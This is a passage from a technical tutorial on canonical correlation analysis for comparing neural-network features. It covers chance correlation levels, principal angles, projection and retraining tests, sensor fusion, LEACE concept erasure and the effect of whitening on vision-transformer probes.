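More examples reduce the problem without these drawbacks. With p features, keeping the chance level below r takes roughly 4p/r² examples, or about 205,000 for 512 features and a level of 0.1. *Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders* cites rules of thumb of 10, 42 or 50 participants per feature. Counting the features in both sets, Moreau and colleagues had about 390 images per feature for CIFAR-10 and 51 segments per feature for SHL. Running more images through a network is much easier than recruiting patients, but several crops of one image do not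 count as independent examples.

### Unstable directions and stable subspaces

When two true canonical correlations are equal, their individual canonical vectors are not meaningful, however much data is used. Sampling error causes the same problem when the correlations are nearly equal. With 1,000 examples, an estimate of a correlation near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.006, so CCA cannot reliably order true values of 0.90 and 0.89. Another sample may give two quite different vectors that span nearly the same plane.

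Principal angles compare the subspaces instead. If the columns of Q and Q′ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of QᵀQ′ are the cosines of the principal angles. Two subspaces of equal dimension are the same if all the angles are zero. An angle of 90° means that some direction in one subspace is perpendicular to every direction in the other.

Suppose one half of the data gives the canonical vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the other half gives (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0). Each vector is 45° from both vectors of the other half, but the principal angles are both 0° because the two pairs span the same plane. If the second half had given (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the principal angles would have been 0° and 90°.

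Angles between weight vectors change with the units of the features. Bykhovskaya and Gorin avoid this by measuring angles between the variates. Multiplying every weight vector by C₁^(1/2) before computing Q and Q′ does the same for subspaces. The multiplication also works for comparing the canonical vectors with the differences between class weight vectors.

Principal angles should also be compared with a chance level. For two random nine-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space, the average squared cosine of the principal angles is 9/64, or about 0.14.

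### Which conclusions survive

The main result of Moreau and colleagues does not depend on the size of the correlations. They computed the canonical vectors on training data and then measured the networks' accuracy on validation data. There is no reason to expect directions that matched only by accident to preserve that accuracy.

The speech studies described earlier depend more on their controls. A layer of the smaller models has 768 features, and 500 word labels provide 499 independent variables. With 5,600 word segments for fitting and no regularisation, features unrelated to the labels would give a top correlation of about 0.63. Huo and Dunbar reported similar word scores, from 0.6 to 0.66. Such scores are convincing only if they come from held-out segments, as Pasad and colleagues' scores do.

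Chance raises the correlations that CCA finds within a sample, so findings of low similarity are usually reliable. Comparisons between layers of different widths are unreliable without calibration, and so are interpretations of a single canonical vector whose correlation is close to its neighbour's.

None of these controls shows what a shared direction represents. Karakasis and Saad warn that flexible enough transformations can produce a high correlation even when the views share nothing real. Held-out data can rule out overfitting, but a direction that represents brightness would pass that test as easily as one that represents the class.

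### A working procedure

1. Split the data into parts for fitting, tuning and testing, using examples that neither network was trained on if possible. Keep related examples in the same part.
2. Record both views for the same examples in the same order. Subtract the means of the fitting part from all three parts.
3. Remove only redundant directions, for instance those that together hold 0.01% of the variance. Compute this cut on the fitting part and reuse it.
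4. Estimate the chance level from the formula. If it is high, collect more examples before trying anything else.
5. Run CCA with several ridge strengths, including very weak ones, and keep the strength with the highest correlations on the tuning part.
6. Measure the correlations on the test part. Shuffle the pairings at least 200 times, testing one correlation after another and stopping at the first failure.
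7. To look for the read subspace of a classifier with K classes, keep K−1 directions. If fewer pass the test, the second view may lack some of the class information, or there may be too few examples. For other purposes, keep the directions that pass, but do not cut between two nearly equal correlations.
8. Repeat the fit on two separate halves of the fitting data and compare the resulting subspaces by their principal angles. If the angles are large, use fewer directions or more data.

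## How well does a network classify when only the top canonical directions are kept?

If the classification layer uses only the top canonical directions, removing everything else from the features should not change its predictions. A projection test checks this without changing the network's weights. Raghu and colleagues ran this kind of test on an image classifier in 2017. Moreau and colleagues repeated it with more ways of choosing directions and with networks that use different sensors.

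### How the projection works

Scale each canonical vector aᵢ so that its variate has variance one, and stack the vectors as the rows of a square matrix B, starting with the highest correlation. If h holds the centred features of one example, Bh lists its canonical variates, yᵢ = aᵢ·h. Let Iₖ be the diagonal matrix that keeps the first k entries of a list and sets the others to zero. The projection is then

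P = B⁻¹IₖB

The matrix B converts the features to canonical variates, Iₖ sets all but the first k to zero, and B⁻¹ converts the result back to the feature coordinates that the classification layer needs. Applying P a second time changes nothing, because the variates it would set to zero are already zero. If k equals the number of features, P leaves the features unchanged.

After projecting the centred features, we must add their means back. Otherwise each logit would shift by its own constant, which could change the predicted class even if the projection had removed nothing useful. The matrix B must also be invertible, which is one reason Moreau and colleagues first drop redundant directions.

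### What happens to a logit

The rows of B form a basis, so we can write any class weight vector as a weighted sum of canonical vectors:

w = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + c₃a₃ + …

Apart from its constant, the logit is then the same weighted sum of canonical variates. The projection keeps the first k terms:

w·h = c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + c₃y₃ + …

w·Ph = c₁y₁ + … + cₖyₖ

The projection leaves a class's logit unchanged for every possible h exactly when all the coefficients of w after the k-th are zero, which means that w lies in the span of the first k canonical vectors. All the logits therefore stay the same exactly when this span contains every class weight vector. For the probabilities to stay the same, the span only has to contain the differences between these vectors, so K−1 directions can be enough for K classes.

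If a class weight vector lies partly outside the span, its logit loses the terms after the k-th. The variates are uncorrelated and have variance one, so the variances of these terms simply add up:

lost variance = cₖ₊₁² + cₖ₊₂² + …

Suppose the difference between two logits has coefficients 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 on four variates. Its variance is 9 + 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 14.25. Keeping only the first two variates removes 1.25, or about 9%, of that variance. Each coefficient is the covariance between the logit difference and a variate, so we can calculate the variance lost when keeping any number of variates from recorded data, without running the projection.

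### Why the projection is not orthogonal

P is generally not an orthogonal projection, because the part of the features it removes is not perpendicular to the part it keeps. In the earlier example with two features and labels as the second view, the first canonical variate is proportional to v = h₁ − 0.8h₂, and the second is h₂, which is uncorrelated with v. If we keep only the first variate, P turns the features (h₁, h₂) into (v, 0), whereas an orthogonal projection onto the line through the first canonical vector would give about (0.61v, −0.49v).

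The output of P lies along (1, 0), which is the first variate's pattern. This holds generally because the columns of B⁻¹ are the canonical variates' patterns. The projection applies the canonical vectors to the features, then rebuilds the features from the patterns.

If performance is unchanged, the class weight vectors have to lie in the span of the kept rows of B. Moreau and colleagues instead write that they lie in the image of the projection, which is the span of the kept patterns. The two spans coincide in whitened coordinates, where P is an orthogonal projection, so the slip does not affect their argument.

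Raghu and colleagues describe their test differently, but it performs the same operation as P. They treat each neuron as the list of its values over the data and project this list orthogonally onto the span of the top variates. This replaces each neuron's values with their best linear prediction from the kept variates, so no other linear function of those variates comes closer to the original logit. For a classifier that reads only h₁, for example, P changes the logit by an amount with variance 0.64, compared with 0.73 for the orthogonal projection in activation space.

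Removing variance from the logit doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. In the same classifier, the logit has a variance of 1.25, and P removes about half of it. Accuracy rises from 69% to 80% because the removed part, 0.8h₂, was only noise.

Accuracy depends only on which logit is highest. It can therefore stay the same after a projection onto the top canonical directions even if the class weight vectors lie partly outside the span of those directions, as long as the parts outside rarely change the predicted class. Comparing the logit differences before and after the projection would be a stricter test.

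### Keeping 25 of 512 directions

Raghu and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random initializations and applied SVCCA to corresponding layers. They then projected one layer's output onto its top k directions, passed the result through the rest of the network and measured accuracy without retraining. They did this for a pooling layer and two fully connected layers.

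With only 25 directions kept in a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, the network classified nearly as accurately as the full network. Accuracy rose steeply over the first few directions and soon levelled off. Raghu and colleagues also tried keeping k randomly chosen neurons, or the k neurons with the highest activations. Both methods needed far more neurons to reach the same accuracy.

They call the result somewhat surprising. It is less surprising for the penultimate layer's features, because the probabilities of ten classes depend on at most nine directions in that layer, however many neurons it has. This limit does not apply to earlier layers.

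Keeping individual neurons is also a weak baseline if the useful directions are spread over many of them. Raghu and colleagues tested for this spread by projecting twice, first onto the top k directions and then onto the m neurons that mattered most to those directions. In the first fully connected layer, even 100 neurons did not preserve the accuracy the network had with the first 20 directions. They concluded that each of these directions is spread over five or more neurons on average.

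A smaller experiment in the same paper gave a less favourable result. The network took a single number as input and learned to compute four functions of it. Raghu and colleagues projected its 200 penultimate features onto the top 2, 6, 15 and 30 directions, and described the output with 30 directions as very similar to the original. A linear layer with four outputs depends on at most four directions, so keeping six would have been enough if SVCCA had ranked those four first.

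A likely reason is that all 200 features depend on the same number. Two such networks can share many smooth functions of the input, and some of these may correlate as strongly as the outputs do. This would violate the condition that the outputs correlate more strongly than anything else in the features.

Raghu and colleagues also used the projection to make networks smaller. Let Q be a matrix with k rows that projects a layer's n activations onto the top k directions. The next layer's product Wh then becomes

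(WQᵀ)(Qh)

The matrix WQᵀ has only k columns, so one can compute it once and store it in place of W. By one estimate, this reduces the parameters and computation to about k/n of the original. The saving is smaller if Q has to be stored as well, because with n inputs and n outputs the two matrices hold 2kn numbers instead of n².

In a CIFAR-10 network, compressing the last five layers before the output one after another, each to 0.35 of its original size, hardly affected performance. Using the network's own logits as the second view gave better results than using another network. This is plausible, because two networks may also share directions that do not affect the output.

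### The design of the later test

Moreau and colleagues wanted to know whether the number of directions needed matches the number of classes. They used two very different tasks:

| | CIFAR-10 | SHL 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Colour image | One minute of data from one smartphone sensor |
| Network | ResNet-56 | Three convolutional and two fully connected layers |
| Classes | 10 | 8 |
| Penultimate features | 64 | 128 |
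| Training examples | 50,000 | 13,000 |
| Validation examples | 10,000 | 3,310 |
| Numbers of directions tested | 1 to 20, 32, 64 | 1 to 16, 32, 64, 128 |

The SHL classes are standing still, walking, running, cycling, and travelling by car, bus, train or subway. Each recording becomes a spectrogram, an image that shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. The researchers stretched the low end of the frequency axis because frequencies of two to three cycles per second best distinguish walking, running and cycling.

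Each network under study was paired with a second network trained from a different random start. The second network was used only to find the canonical vectors, with its penultimate features as the second view.

They compared seven ways of choosing what to keep:

- the canonical directions with the highest correlations
- the canonical directions with the lowest correlations
- randomly chosen canonical directions
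- the directions with the most variance, found with PCA
- randomly chosen neurons
- the neurons with the highest activations
- a random subspace, using an orthogonal projection

Raghu and colleagues had already compared the top canonical directions with random neurons and with highly active neurons. The top directions might do well because canonical variates are uncorrelated, so k of them contain less redundant information than k neurons do. Testing random canonical directions checks this explanation, since they should then do well too. Comparing random neurons with a random subspace tests whether individual neurons have a special role.

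### Results with the same sensor

On both tasks, the original classification layer reached almost its maximum performance with only as many top canonical directions as there were classes, which meant 10 of 64 directions for CIFAR-10 and 8 of 128 for SHL. Moreau and colleagues repeated the experiment five times for each curve. The top principal components also did well, so it is unclear whether CCA is necessary.

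Networks performed worst when the researchers kept only the directions with the lowest correlations. Performance stayed at its minimum even when they kept the bottom half of all directions, 32 for CIFAR-10 or 64 for SHL. This test helps show where class information is missing, which testing the top directions alone cannot do. If class information were spread evenly over the canonical directions, the bottom half should have preserved a good deal of it. In terms of the lost-variance formula, the logit differences must have had little useful variance in that half.

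Random canonical directions did worse than random neurons, so the lack of redundancy cannot explain the success of the top directions. Results for the random canonical directions also varied unusually widely between repeats. Moreau and colleagues suggest that CCA separates the class directions from the rest, so a random set of canonical directions either includes a particular class direction or misses it completely. Random neurons and random subspaces usually overlap a little with every class direction.

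A calculation supports this explanation. If exactly nine of the 64 canonical directions in the CIFAR-10 network affect the probabilities, ten directions chosen at random would include 1.4 of the nine on average, and about one choice in five would include none. If seven of the 128 directions in an SHL network affect the probabilities, a random choice of eight would miss all seven 63% of the time.

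In the original layer, random neurons performed about as well as random subspaces. Moreau and colleagues conclude that individual neurons have no special role in classification. This agrees with the earlier finding that the useful directions are spread over several neurons.

The results do not settle whether K−1 directions are enough. The researchers also tested K−1 but discuss only K. Removing one of the top K directions would not reduce accuracy if that direction mainly shifted all the logits equally or did not affect them.

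### Results across sensors

For their main experiment, Moreau and colleagues chose three signals from the SHL data: the overall strength of the acceleration (from the accelerometer), the speed of rotation around one axis of the phone (from the gyrometer), and the overall strength of the magnetic field (from the magnetometer). Far from magnetic objects, the magnetic field stays near 40 microtesla, the strength of the Earth's field, but it can reach 200 microtesla near an electric motor.

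Each network had learned from one sensor. The average F1 scores over three random starts were 89% for the accelerometer, 80% for the gyrometer and 67% for the magnetometer. The researchers ran CCA on pairs of networks with different sensors, using simultaneous recordings. They then projected one network's features onto the top directions it shared with the other and tested that network's original classification layer on the result.

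Performance peaked at roughly 10 to 20 directions and was a few points lower with eight. The peak's position is approximate because Moreau and colleagues tested every number of directions up to 16 and then skipped to 32. They conclude that the top canonical directions and the class weight vectors overlap considerably, though they match less closely than for networks with the same sensor.

The missing class information is therefore in the directions ranked just below the top eight. This would be very unlikely if the ranking were unrelated to the classes, because sixteen randomly chosen canonical directions would include, on average, fewer than one of the seven that can affect the probabilities.

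A class direction could rank low for either of the two reasons discussed earlier. One sensor may barely register the difference between two classes, or the sensors may share information unrelated to the classes. For example, accelerometers and gyrometers both respond to the way a person holds the phone.

Someone who uses CCA with a different sensor should keep more than K−1 directions, or check accuracy as they add more. Keeping only as many directions as there are classes would lower accuracy by a few points here, while keeping 16 of 128 would still remove most of the feature space.

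### Adding canonical variates or adding logits

The result matters for combining sensors. Ahmad and Khan (2019), in *Human Action Recognition Using Deep Multilevel Multimodal (M2) Fusion*, used CCA to combine data from a depth camera and motion sensors worn on the body. Theirs is one of the two methods mentioned earlier that add matched canonical variates, here scaled to variance one. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates classes by the widest margin, then recognised the action from these sums.

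Suppose two networks have identical logits and the top canonical vectors span the class weight vectors in both. Their matched variates are then equal, and a linear classifier can recover the summed logits from the summed variates. For less similar networks, let y and y′ be the top variates of the two networks, and write their logits, without the constants, as Gy and G′y′. A classifier that applies G to the summed variates computes

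G(y + y′) = Gy + Gy′

while the sum of the logits is Gy + G′y′. These are nearly the same if G and G′ are similar, which means that both networks combine the matched variates into logits in much the same proportions. In that case the two methods are roughly equivalent, as Moreau and colleagues argue, and adding the logits is the simpler one.

The methods can differ considerably if one network is much more accurate than the other. In the earlier example with noise that the networks cannot cancel, one network classified 98% of inputs correctly and the other 69%. Scaling both canonical variates to variance one gives them equal weight, although one is much noisier. A classifier that receives only their sum is right 91% of the time, which is worse than the better network alone.

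Adding the networks' logits can avoid this problem. If each network's probabilities correctly reflect its uncertainty, the less accurate network produces smaller differences between its logits and so has less influence on the sum. In the example, adding the logits raises the better network's accuracy from 97.7% to 98.0%. The two methods are therefore not always equivalent, and in this case the simpler one, adding logits, is more accurate. Real networks are often too confident, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

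The results of Ahmad and Khan also suggest that CCA is unnecessary. Two of their systems used the same features and differed only in the last stage. One added the canonical variates, while the other trained a support vector machine for each kind of data and took the higher score for each action. On three collections of recorded actions, the accuracies were:

| Collection | Adding canonical variates | Taking the higher score |
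|---|---|---|
| UTD-MHAD | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Berkeley MHAD | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| UTD Kinect V2 | 99.6% | 99.8% |

The differences are small, and accuracy was already close to 100%. Taking the higher of two scores also differs from adding logits. Ahmad and Khan first shrank the depth features to the size of the motion features, so the original logits may no longer have been exact weighted sums of what remained. Their system performed well without CCA, but the comparison does not directly test the equivalence.

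For the SHL data, Moreau, Vassilev and Chen (2021), in *Data Fusion for Deep Learning on Transport Mode Detection*, compared 13 ways of combining sensors. Some joined the inputs before training, others joined the features of separate networks, and others combined their predictions. Most performed about equally well, and none of the more elaborate methods from the literature beat simply combining the predictions. These are the average validation F1 scores of four of the methods over five runs:

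| Sensors | Joined features | Averaged probabilities | Averaged logits | Weighted logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer and gyrometer | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| Accelerometer and magnetometer | 91.7% | 91.8% | 91.7% | 92.2% |
| All three | 91.9% | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.0% |

For the last column, the system learned how much weight to give each sensor's logits. A single method's scores typically varied by about half a point to one point between runs, so most differences within a row are not meaningful.

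The 13 methods did not include adding canonical variates, so the claim that this is equivalent to adding logits rests on the projection tests and the algebra, not on a direct comparison. That comparison would be easy to make with the same networks. The accelerometer and magnetometer would be the most informative pair because their accuracies differ most.

### Similar directions and unequal accuracy

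Moreau and colleagues do not explain why networks with such similar features have such different F1 scores. Noise that a network cannot cancel could account for the difference, as the earlier example showed. The projection test is compatible with this explanation because it uses only the order of the canonical correlations. The same directions would pass the test if their correlations were 0.95 and the next highest was 0.9, or if they were 0.4 and the next highest was 0.1.

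The test can therefore show that two networks share class directions, but not that the values along those directions agree closely. To test whether noise explains the puzzle, one could measure the canonical correlations on validation data and compare each variate with the true classes. If it does, the magnetometer's variates should follow the classes less closely than the accelerometer's, even when the two sets form matched pairs.

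The scores for combined sensors fit this explanation. In the fusion study, the accelerometer alone reached 89.1%, and averaging its logits with those of the much weaker magnetometer raised the score to 91.7%, so the magnetometer must have contributed something the accelerometer lacked. It may have recognised some classes better, or its errors may have occurred on different examples. Either is possible even if both networks have similar class directions.

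This weakens Moreau and colleagues' suggestion that adding many sensors may be unnecessary because the networks would compute similar information. Two noisy measurements of the same quantity are usually better than one, and the directions alone do not show how much a second sensor would help.

The fusion study gives a better reason to use fewer sensors. On the separate test data, Moreau and colleagues' best system, which used four signals, reached 90.0%, compared with 87.4% for the accelerometer alone. They note that such a gain may not justify the extra energy the additional sensors use.

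## What does retraining the classification layer show?

The projection test leaves the original classification layer in place, so low accuracy can have two causes. The projection may have removed the class information from the features, or it may have removed only the directions this layer uses and left the same information elsewhere in the features. To tell these apart, Moreau and colleagues fitted a new classification layer to the projected features, with the same hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) as in the original training.

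Suppose two features both equal the class signal, +1 or −1, plus a little independent noise, and the classification layer uses only the first. If we remove the first feature, the original layer's accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance. A retrained layer learns to use the second feature, and accuracy returns to nearly 100%. If we remove both features, accuracy stays at 50% even after retraining. Low accuracy before retraining therefore means that the projection removed directions the original layer uses, and if accuracy is still low after retraining, the projection removed class information that any linear layer could have used.

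Moreau and colleagues make the stronger claim that low accuracy after retraining guarantees that all useful information has been removed, but a linear layer cannot use all the information in its input. In the earlier example, where the class depends on whether two inputs agree, features that keep x₁ and x₂ but lose their product still determine the class, yet a new linear layer would be right only half the time. The claim also assumes that training finds a good layer, which it does not always do.

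### Retraining on the least correlated directions

With the original layer, keeping only the directions with the lowest canonical correlations reduced performance to its minimum. After retraining, these directions still performed much worse than random ones. Moreau and colleagues conclude that keeping only the least correlated directions removes most of the class information, including information the original layer did not use.

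A short calculation shows why this is likely when the second network is accurate. If there are two classes, and a weighted sum of the second network's features has a correlation of r with the true class, then any direction in the first network that is uncorrelated with this sum can have a correlation of at most √(1 − r²) with the class. This limit is 0.31 when r is 0.95 but rises to 0.8 when r is 0.6, so a weak second network could leave a lot of class information among the least correlated directions. Moreau and colleagues report retraining only for pairs of networks with the same sensor. Repeating it with the magnetometer network as the second view would be a harder test.

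Random subspaces and randomly chosen neurons had done equally well with the original layer, but random subspaces did better after retraining. Moreau and colleagues call these neurons "canonical components", after the canonical basis of the feature space, but they are not directions found by CCA. The researchers suspect that dropout explains the difference. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, which encourages a network to store the same information in several of them. A random set of neurons may then hold several copies of one signal and none of another, whereas every direction in a random subspace mixes all the neurons. The original layer was trained on features that included the copies, but a new layer can adapt to features without them. Training the same networks without dropout would test this explanation.

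The paper describes the new layer as trained on the projected validation set in one passage, but on the training set in the figure caption and the description of the datasets. Fitting and testing the layer on the same validation data would inflate the results. The effect would be small for CIFAR-10, where the layer has 650 parameters and there are 10,000 validation images, and larger for SHL, with 1,032 parameters and 3,310 segments. For both datasets, it would tend to raise all the curves, so it can't explain why the least correlated directions did so badly.

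### Removing all linear class information

When the second view is the labels, theory predicts exactly what retraining on the least correlated directions can achieve. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, wanted to remove a concept such as gender from a network's features so that no linear classifier could detect it, while changing the features as little as possible. Their solution, in the notation used here, is

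r(h) = h − S₁⁻¹QS₁(h − μ)

where μ is the mean of the features and S₁ is the whitening matrix. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the columns of S₁C₁₂, where C₁₂ holds the covariances between the features and the one-hot labels. The formula centres and whitens the features, picks out the part that correlates with the labels, converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it.

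The columns of S₁C₁₂ span the same space as the whitened canonical vectors with a correlation above zero. LEACE is therefore the projection from the previous section, with labels as the second view. It keeps only the canonical directions whose correlation is zero, and removes at most K−1 directions.

Belrose and colleagues prove that three conditions are equivalent:

- no linear classifier achieves a lower expected loss than a constant prediction, for any convex loss
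- every class has the same mean feature vector
- every feature has zero covariance with every one-hot label

Cross-entropy is a convex loss, so the result covers the usual way of training a classification layer. Equal means are enough because, by Jensen's inequality, replacing every example with the mean of its class can't increase a linear classifier's average loss when the loss is convex. If all the class means are equal, the classifier then gives every example the same scores, so it can do no better than a constant.

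Removing a signal requires removing its pattern rather than the weights used to compute it. In the earlier example with labels as the second view, the canonical variate was v = h₁ − 0.8h₂ and its pattern was (1, 0). LEACE subtracts v times the pattern, which turns (h₁, h₂) into (0.8h₂, h₂). The average of h₂ is the same in both classes, so a new layer can do no better than chance. Removing the canonical vector (1, −0.8) with an orthogonal projection would instead leave the sum 0.8h₁ + h₂, from which a new layer could still classify 59% of examples correctly.

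An older method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier, projects out its weight vectors, and repeats this on what remains. Belrose and colleagues compared it with LEACE on BERT, removing information about 18 parts of speech. Twenty rounds of the older method removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still do better than always choosing the most common part of speech. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, which is K−1.

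The guarantee applies to the loss, not to accuracy. Suppose a feature is always 0 in one class, and in the other it is 1 two-thirds of the time and −2 otherwise. Both means are 0, so training with cross-entropy gives the feature a weight of zero. But if the classes are equally common, a threshold at 0.5 would classify 83% of examples correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that, for the same reason, some linear scores can still be useful for ranking examples when the class means are equal. A nonlinear classifier may recover even more information about the class.

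Belrose and colleagues also give an example of how retraining can change what a layer uses. They removed gender from BERT's features for short biographies and measured how well a linear classifier predicted each person's profession:

| | Accuracy | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Original features | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Gender removed, same classifier | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Gender removed, new classifier | 78.1% | 0.158 |

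The gap measures how differently the classifier performs on women and men with the same profession. The new classifier regained some accuracy, but most of the gap came back too. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to gender across all the biographies. The features can still differ between women and men within a single profession.

### When the form of the projection matters

Two projections can remove the same directions and still give the classification layer different features. In the two-feature example, the original layer responds differently to (v, 0) and (0.61v, −0.49v), but a new layer can recover v from either.

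*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves in general that if two projections set the same directions to zero and the loss has a unique minimum, new layers trained without regularisation make identical predictions. This holds because an invertible linear map connects the two sets of projected features. The predictions generally differ if training penalises large weights or if the original layer stays in place.

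Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B without retraining it. Using LEACE raised the model's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Using spectral attribute removal, which removes the directions of covariance with the labels but ignores correlations between features, raised it to 3.24. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69. An accuracy measured before retraining therefore depends on how the projection rebuilds the features, as well as on which directions it keeps.

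### Class information that the trained layer neglects

Other researchers have used retraining to correct classifiers that rely on spurious features, which accompany a class in the training data but do not define it. The Waterbirds dataset is a standard test of this problem. In 95% of its training images, waterbirds appear against water and landbirds against land. Networks learn to rely on the background and often misclassify birds that appear against the other one.

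Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on these images. They then replaced its classification layer with one fitted to a smaller set in which each combination of bird and background was equally common. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The rest of the network was unchanged, so its features must already have contained the information needed to classify these images. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both datasets, because the spurious feature helps with typical images.

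A more extreme experiment used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a coat or a dress in the bottom half. In training, the digit always matched the garment, and the network learned to rely on the digit alone. On images where the halves did not match, its accuracy was 0%. A new classification layer trained on balanced data could still recognise the garment from the same features with high accuracy. The new layer did less well when the bottom half showed a car or a truck, which are harder to tell apart.

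High accuracy after retraining does not show that the original layer used the information. *HSFM* (2026) keeps the feature extractor frozen, on the grounds that the fault often lies in the decision rule rather than the features. However, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

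The result also depends on the data used for retraining. Earlier work had found that a new layer could help even if its data were as unbalanced as the original training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that neural collapse explained this. The features might collapse on the training images but not on new ones, so a new layer would learn from more varied examples. They found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual length of training. They then varied the ratio of rare to common combinations from 0.05 to 1, separately in the original training data and the retraining data. The new layer did clearly better only when its data were more balanced than the original training data.

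The background in Waterbirds predicts the class in ordinary training data, so a retraining test on that data would count the background as class information. The background could also rank highly in CCA between two networks trained on these images, like brightness in the earlier example.

In a Waterbirds network, the single direction that the classification layer uses mixes the bird with the background. Keeping only this direction would leave the original accuracy unchanged, but a new layer would receive one number per image and could not separate the bird from the background. Anyone who may want to retrain the layer for different conditions should therefore keep more than K−1 directions.

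### New classifiers for vision transformers

*Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis* reports the largest gains from applying CCA and then training a new classifier. In that paper, Lewis, Gregor and Santos-Villalobos used vision transformers of four sizes: ViT-T (192 features), ViT-S (384), ViT-B (768) and ViT-L (1,024). All were already trained to classify ImageNet images. The researchers discarded the original classification layers, averaged the last attention block's output over the image and scaled each feature vector to length one.

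They then applied CCA to the features of two models and trained a new linear classifier on the canonical variates. They used 10% of the ImageNet training images, split equally among the 1,000 classes. Pairing ViT-B with ViT-S, which has half as many features, reduces ViT-B from 768 dimensions to 384. Accuracy rose from 68.6% with all the original features to 73.1% with CCA. PCA with the same number of dimensions gave 68.4%.

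The table compares these results with what CCA achieved when it kept every direction of a model, which required a second model with at least as many features:

| Model | Directions kept | Original features | PCA | CCA | CCA with all directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 192 of 384 | 63.3% | 61.9% | 65.9% | 68.4% |
| ViT-B | 384 of 768 | 68.6% | 68.4% | 73.1% | 74.7% |
| ViT-B | 192 of 768 | 68.6% | 65.8% | 69.9% | 74.7% |
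| ViT-L | 768 of 1,024 | 79.6% | 79.8% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| ViT-L | 384 of 1,024 | 79.6% | 79.4% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| ViT-L | 192 of 1,024 | 79.6% | 78.1% | 76.3% | 81.2% |

Lewis and colleagues conclude that agreement between models identifies useful directions better than variance does. They also interpret the gains at unchanged dimension as structure transferring from one model to the other. The last column of the table casts doubt on both interpretations. In every row, CCA did 0.3 to 4.9 points worse when it selected some of the directions than when it kept them all, so the improvement over the original features must come from something other than selection.

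### Selection or whitening?

The clearest case is ViT-T, which has the fewest features and therefore always keeps all 192 dimensions. Its accuracy rose from 34.2% to 44.7% with ViT-S as the second model and to 44.8% with either ViT-B or ViT-L. Lewis and colleagues compute the new features as

h′ = US₁(h − μ)

where S₁ whitens the features and U contains the canonical vectors in whitened coordinates as its rows. When CCA keeps every direction, U is a square matrix that only rotates or reflects the whitened features. The whole map is then invertible, provided that the original features are not redundant.

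An invertible linear map doesn't change which weighted sums are possible, so the best possible linear classifier is equally good before and after the transformation. Since CCA has not removed any harmful directions and the second model has not added any information, the gain of more than ten points must come from how training finds the classifier.

The second model affects only the rotation U, and the choice of rotation should not matter. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) prove in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* that when random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, gradient descent depends on the inputs only through the dot products between examples. A rotation leaves these dot products unchanged. This explains why three choices of second model, of very different sizes, gave almost the same result. In another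 experiment, the second model was a ViT-T that had never been fine-tuned on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and accuracy still reached 45.0%.

Whitening, however, can make a large difference to training. Each original feature vector has length one, so the variances of the 192 features sum to at most 1 and average at most 1/192, compared with an average of 1 after whitening. For a squared loss, the error along a direction with variance λ shrinks as exp(−λt) over training time t, so removing 99% of it takes about 4.6 units of time if λ is 1, but about 880 if λ is 1/192. Lewis and colleagues trained all the ImageNet classifiers for 100 epochs with the same learning rate, which may have been too little training for the original features.

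They also used weight decay, which penalises large weights. A direction with less variance needs a larger weight to have the same effect on the scores. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that the penalty for using a direction is inversely proportional to its variance. The penalty is therefore 192 times as large for a direction with a variance of 1/192 as for one with a variance of 1, a difference that whitening removes.

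Holstege, Wouters and colleagues whitened the features of a single network, without a second view. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background by 13.5 points. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the change was not statistically significant. Whitening alone can therefore produce gains as large as those of Lewis and colleagues, but not on every task.

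A fair test of CCA would compare it with whitened versions of the alternatives. If this explanation is right, whitening ViT-T's features without a second model should also give about 44.8%. For ViT-B, the test could keep the top 384 canonical directions, the top 384 principal components or 384 random directions, whiten each set and train until the loss stops falling. Keeping half the directions reduced ViT-B's accuracy by only 1.6 points, which is useful for compression, but without these controls we don't know whether the CCA directions are better than those from PCA.

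Even a fair comparison on ImageNet could not show whether CCA finds a small read subspace, because with 1,000 classes the read subspace can fill all 768 dimensions of ViT-B's features. Any direction CCA removes may therefore carry some class information.

Slow training could also have affected Moreau and colleagues' retraining test. They converted the kept variates back to the original coordinates, so the features had their natural variances, and they reused the original hyperparameters. If the least correlated directions also have little variance, the new layer may have learned too slowly to use all the class information in them. Whitening the projected features or training for longer would rule this out.

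### The failure on Caltech-101

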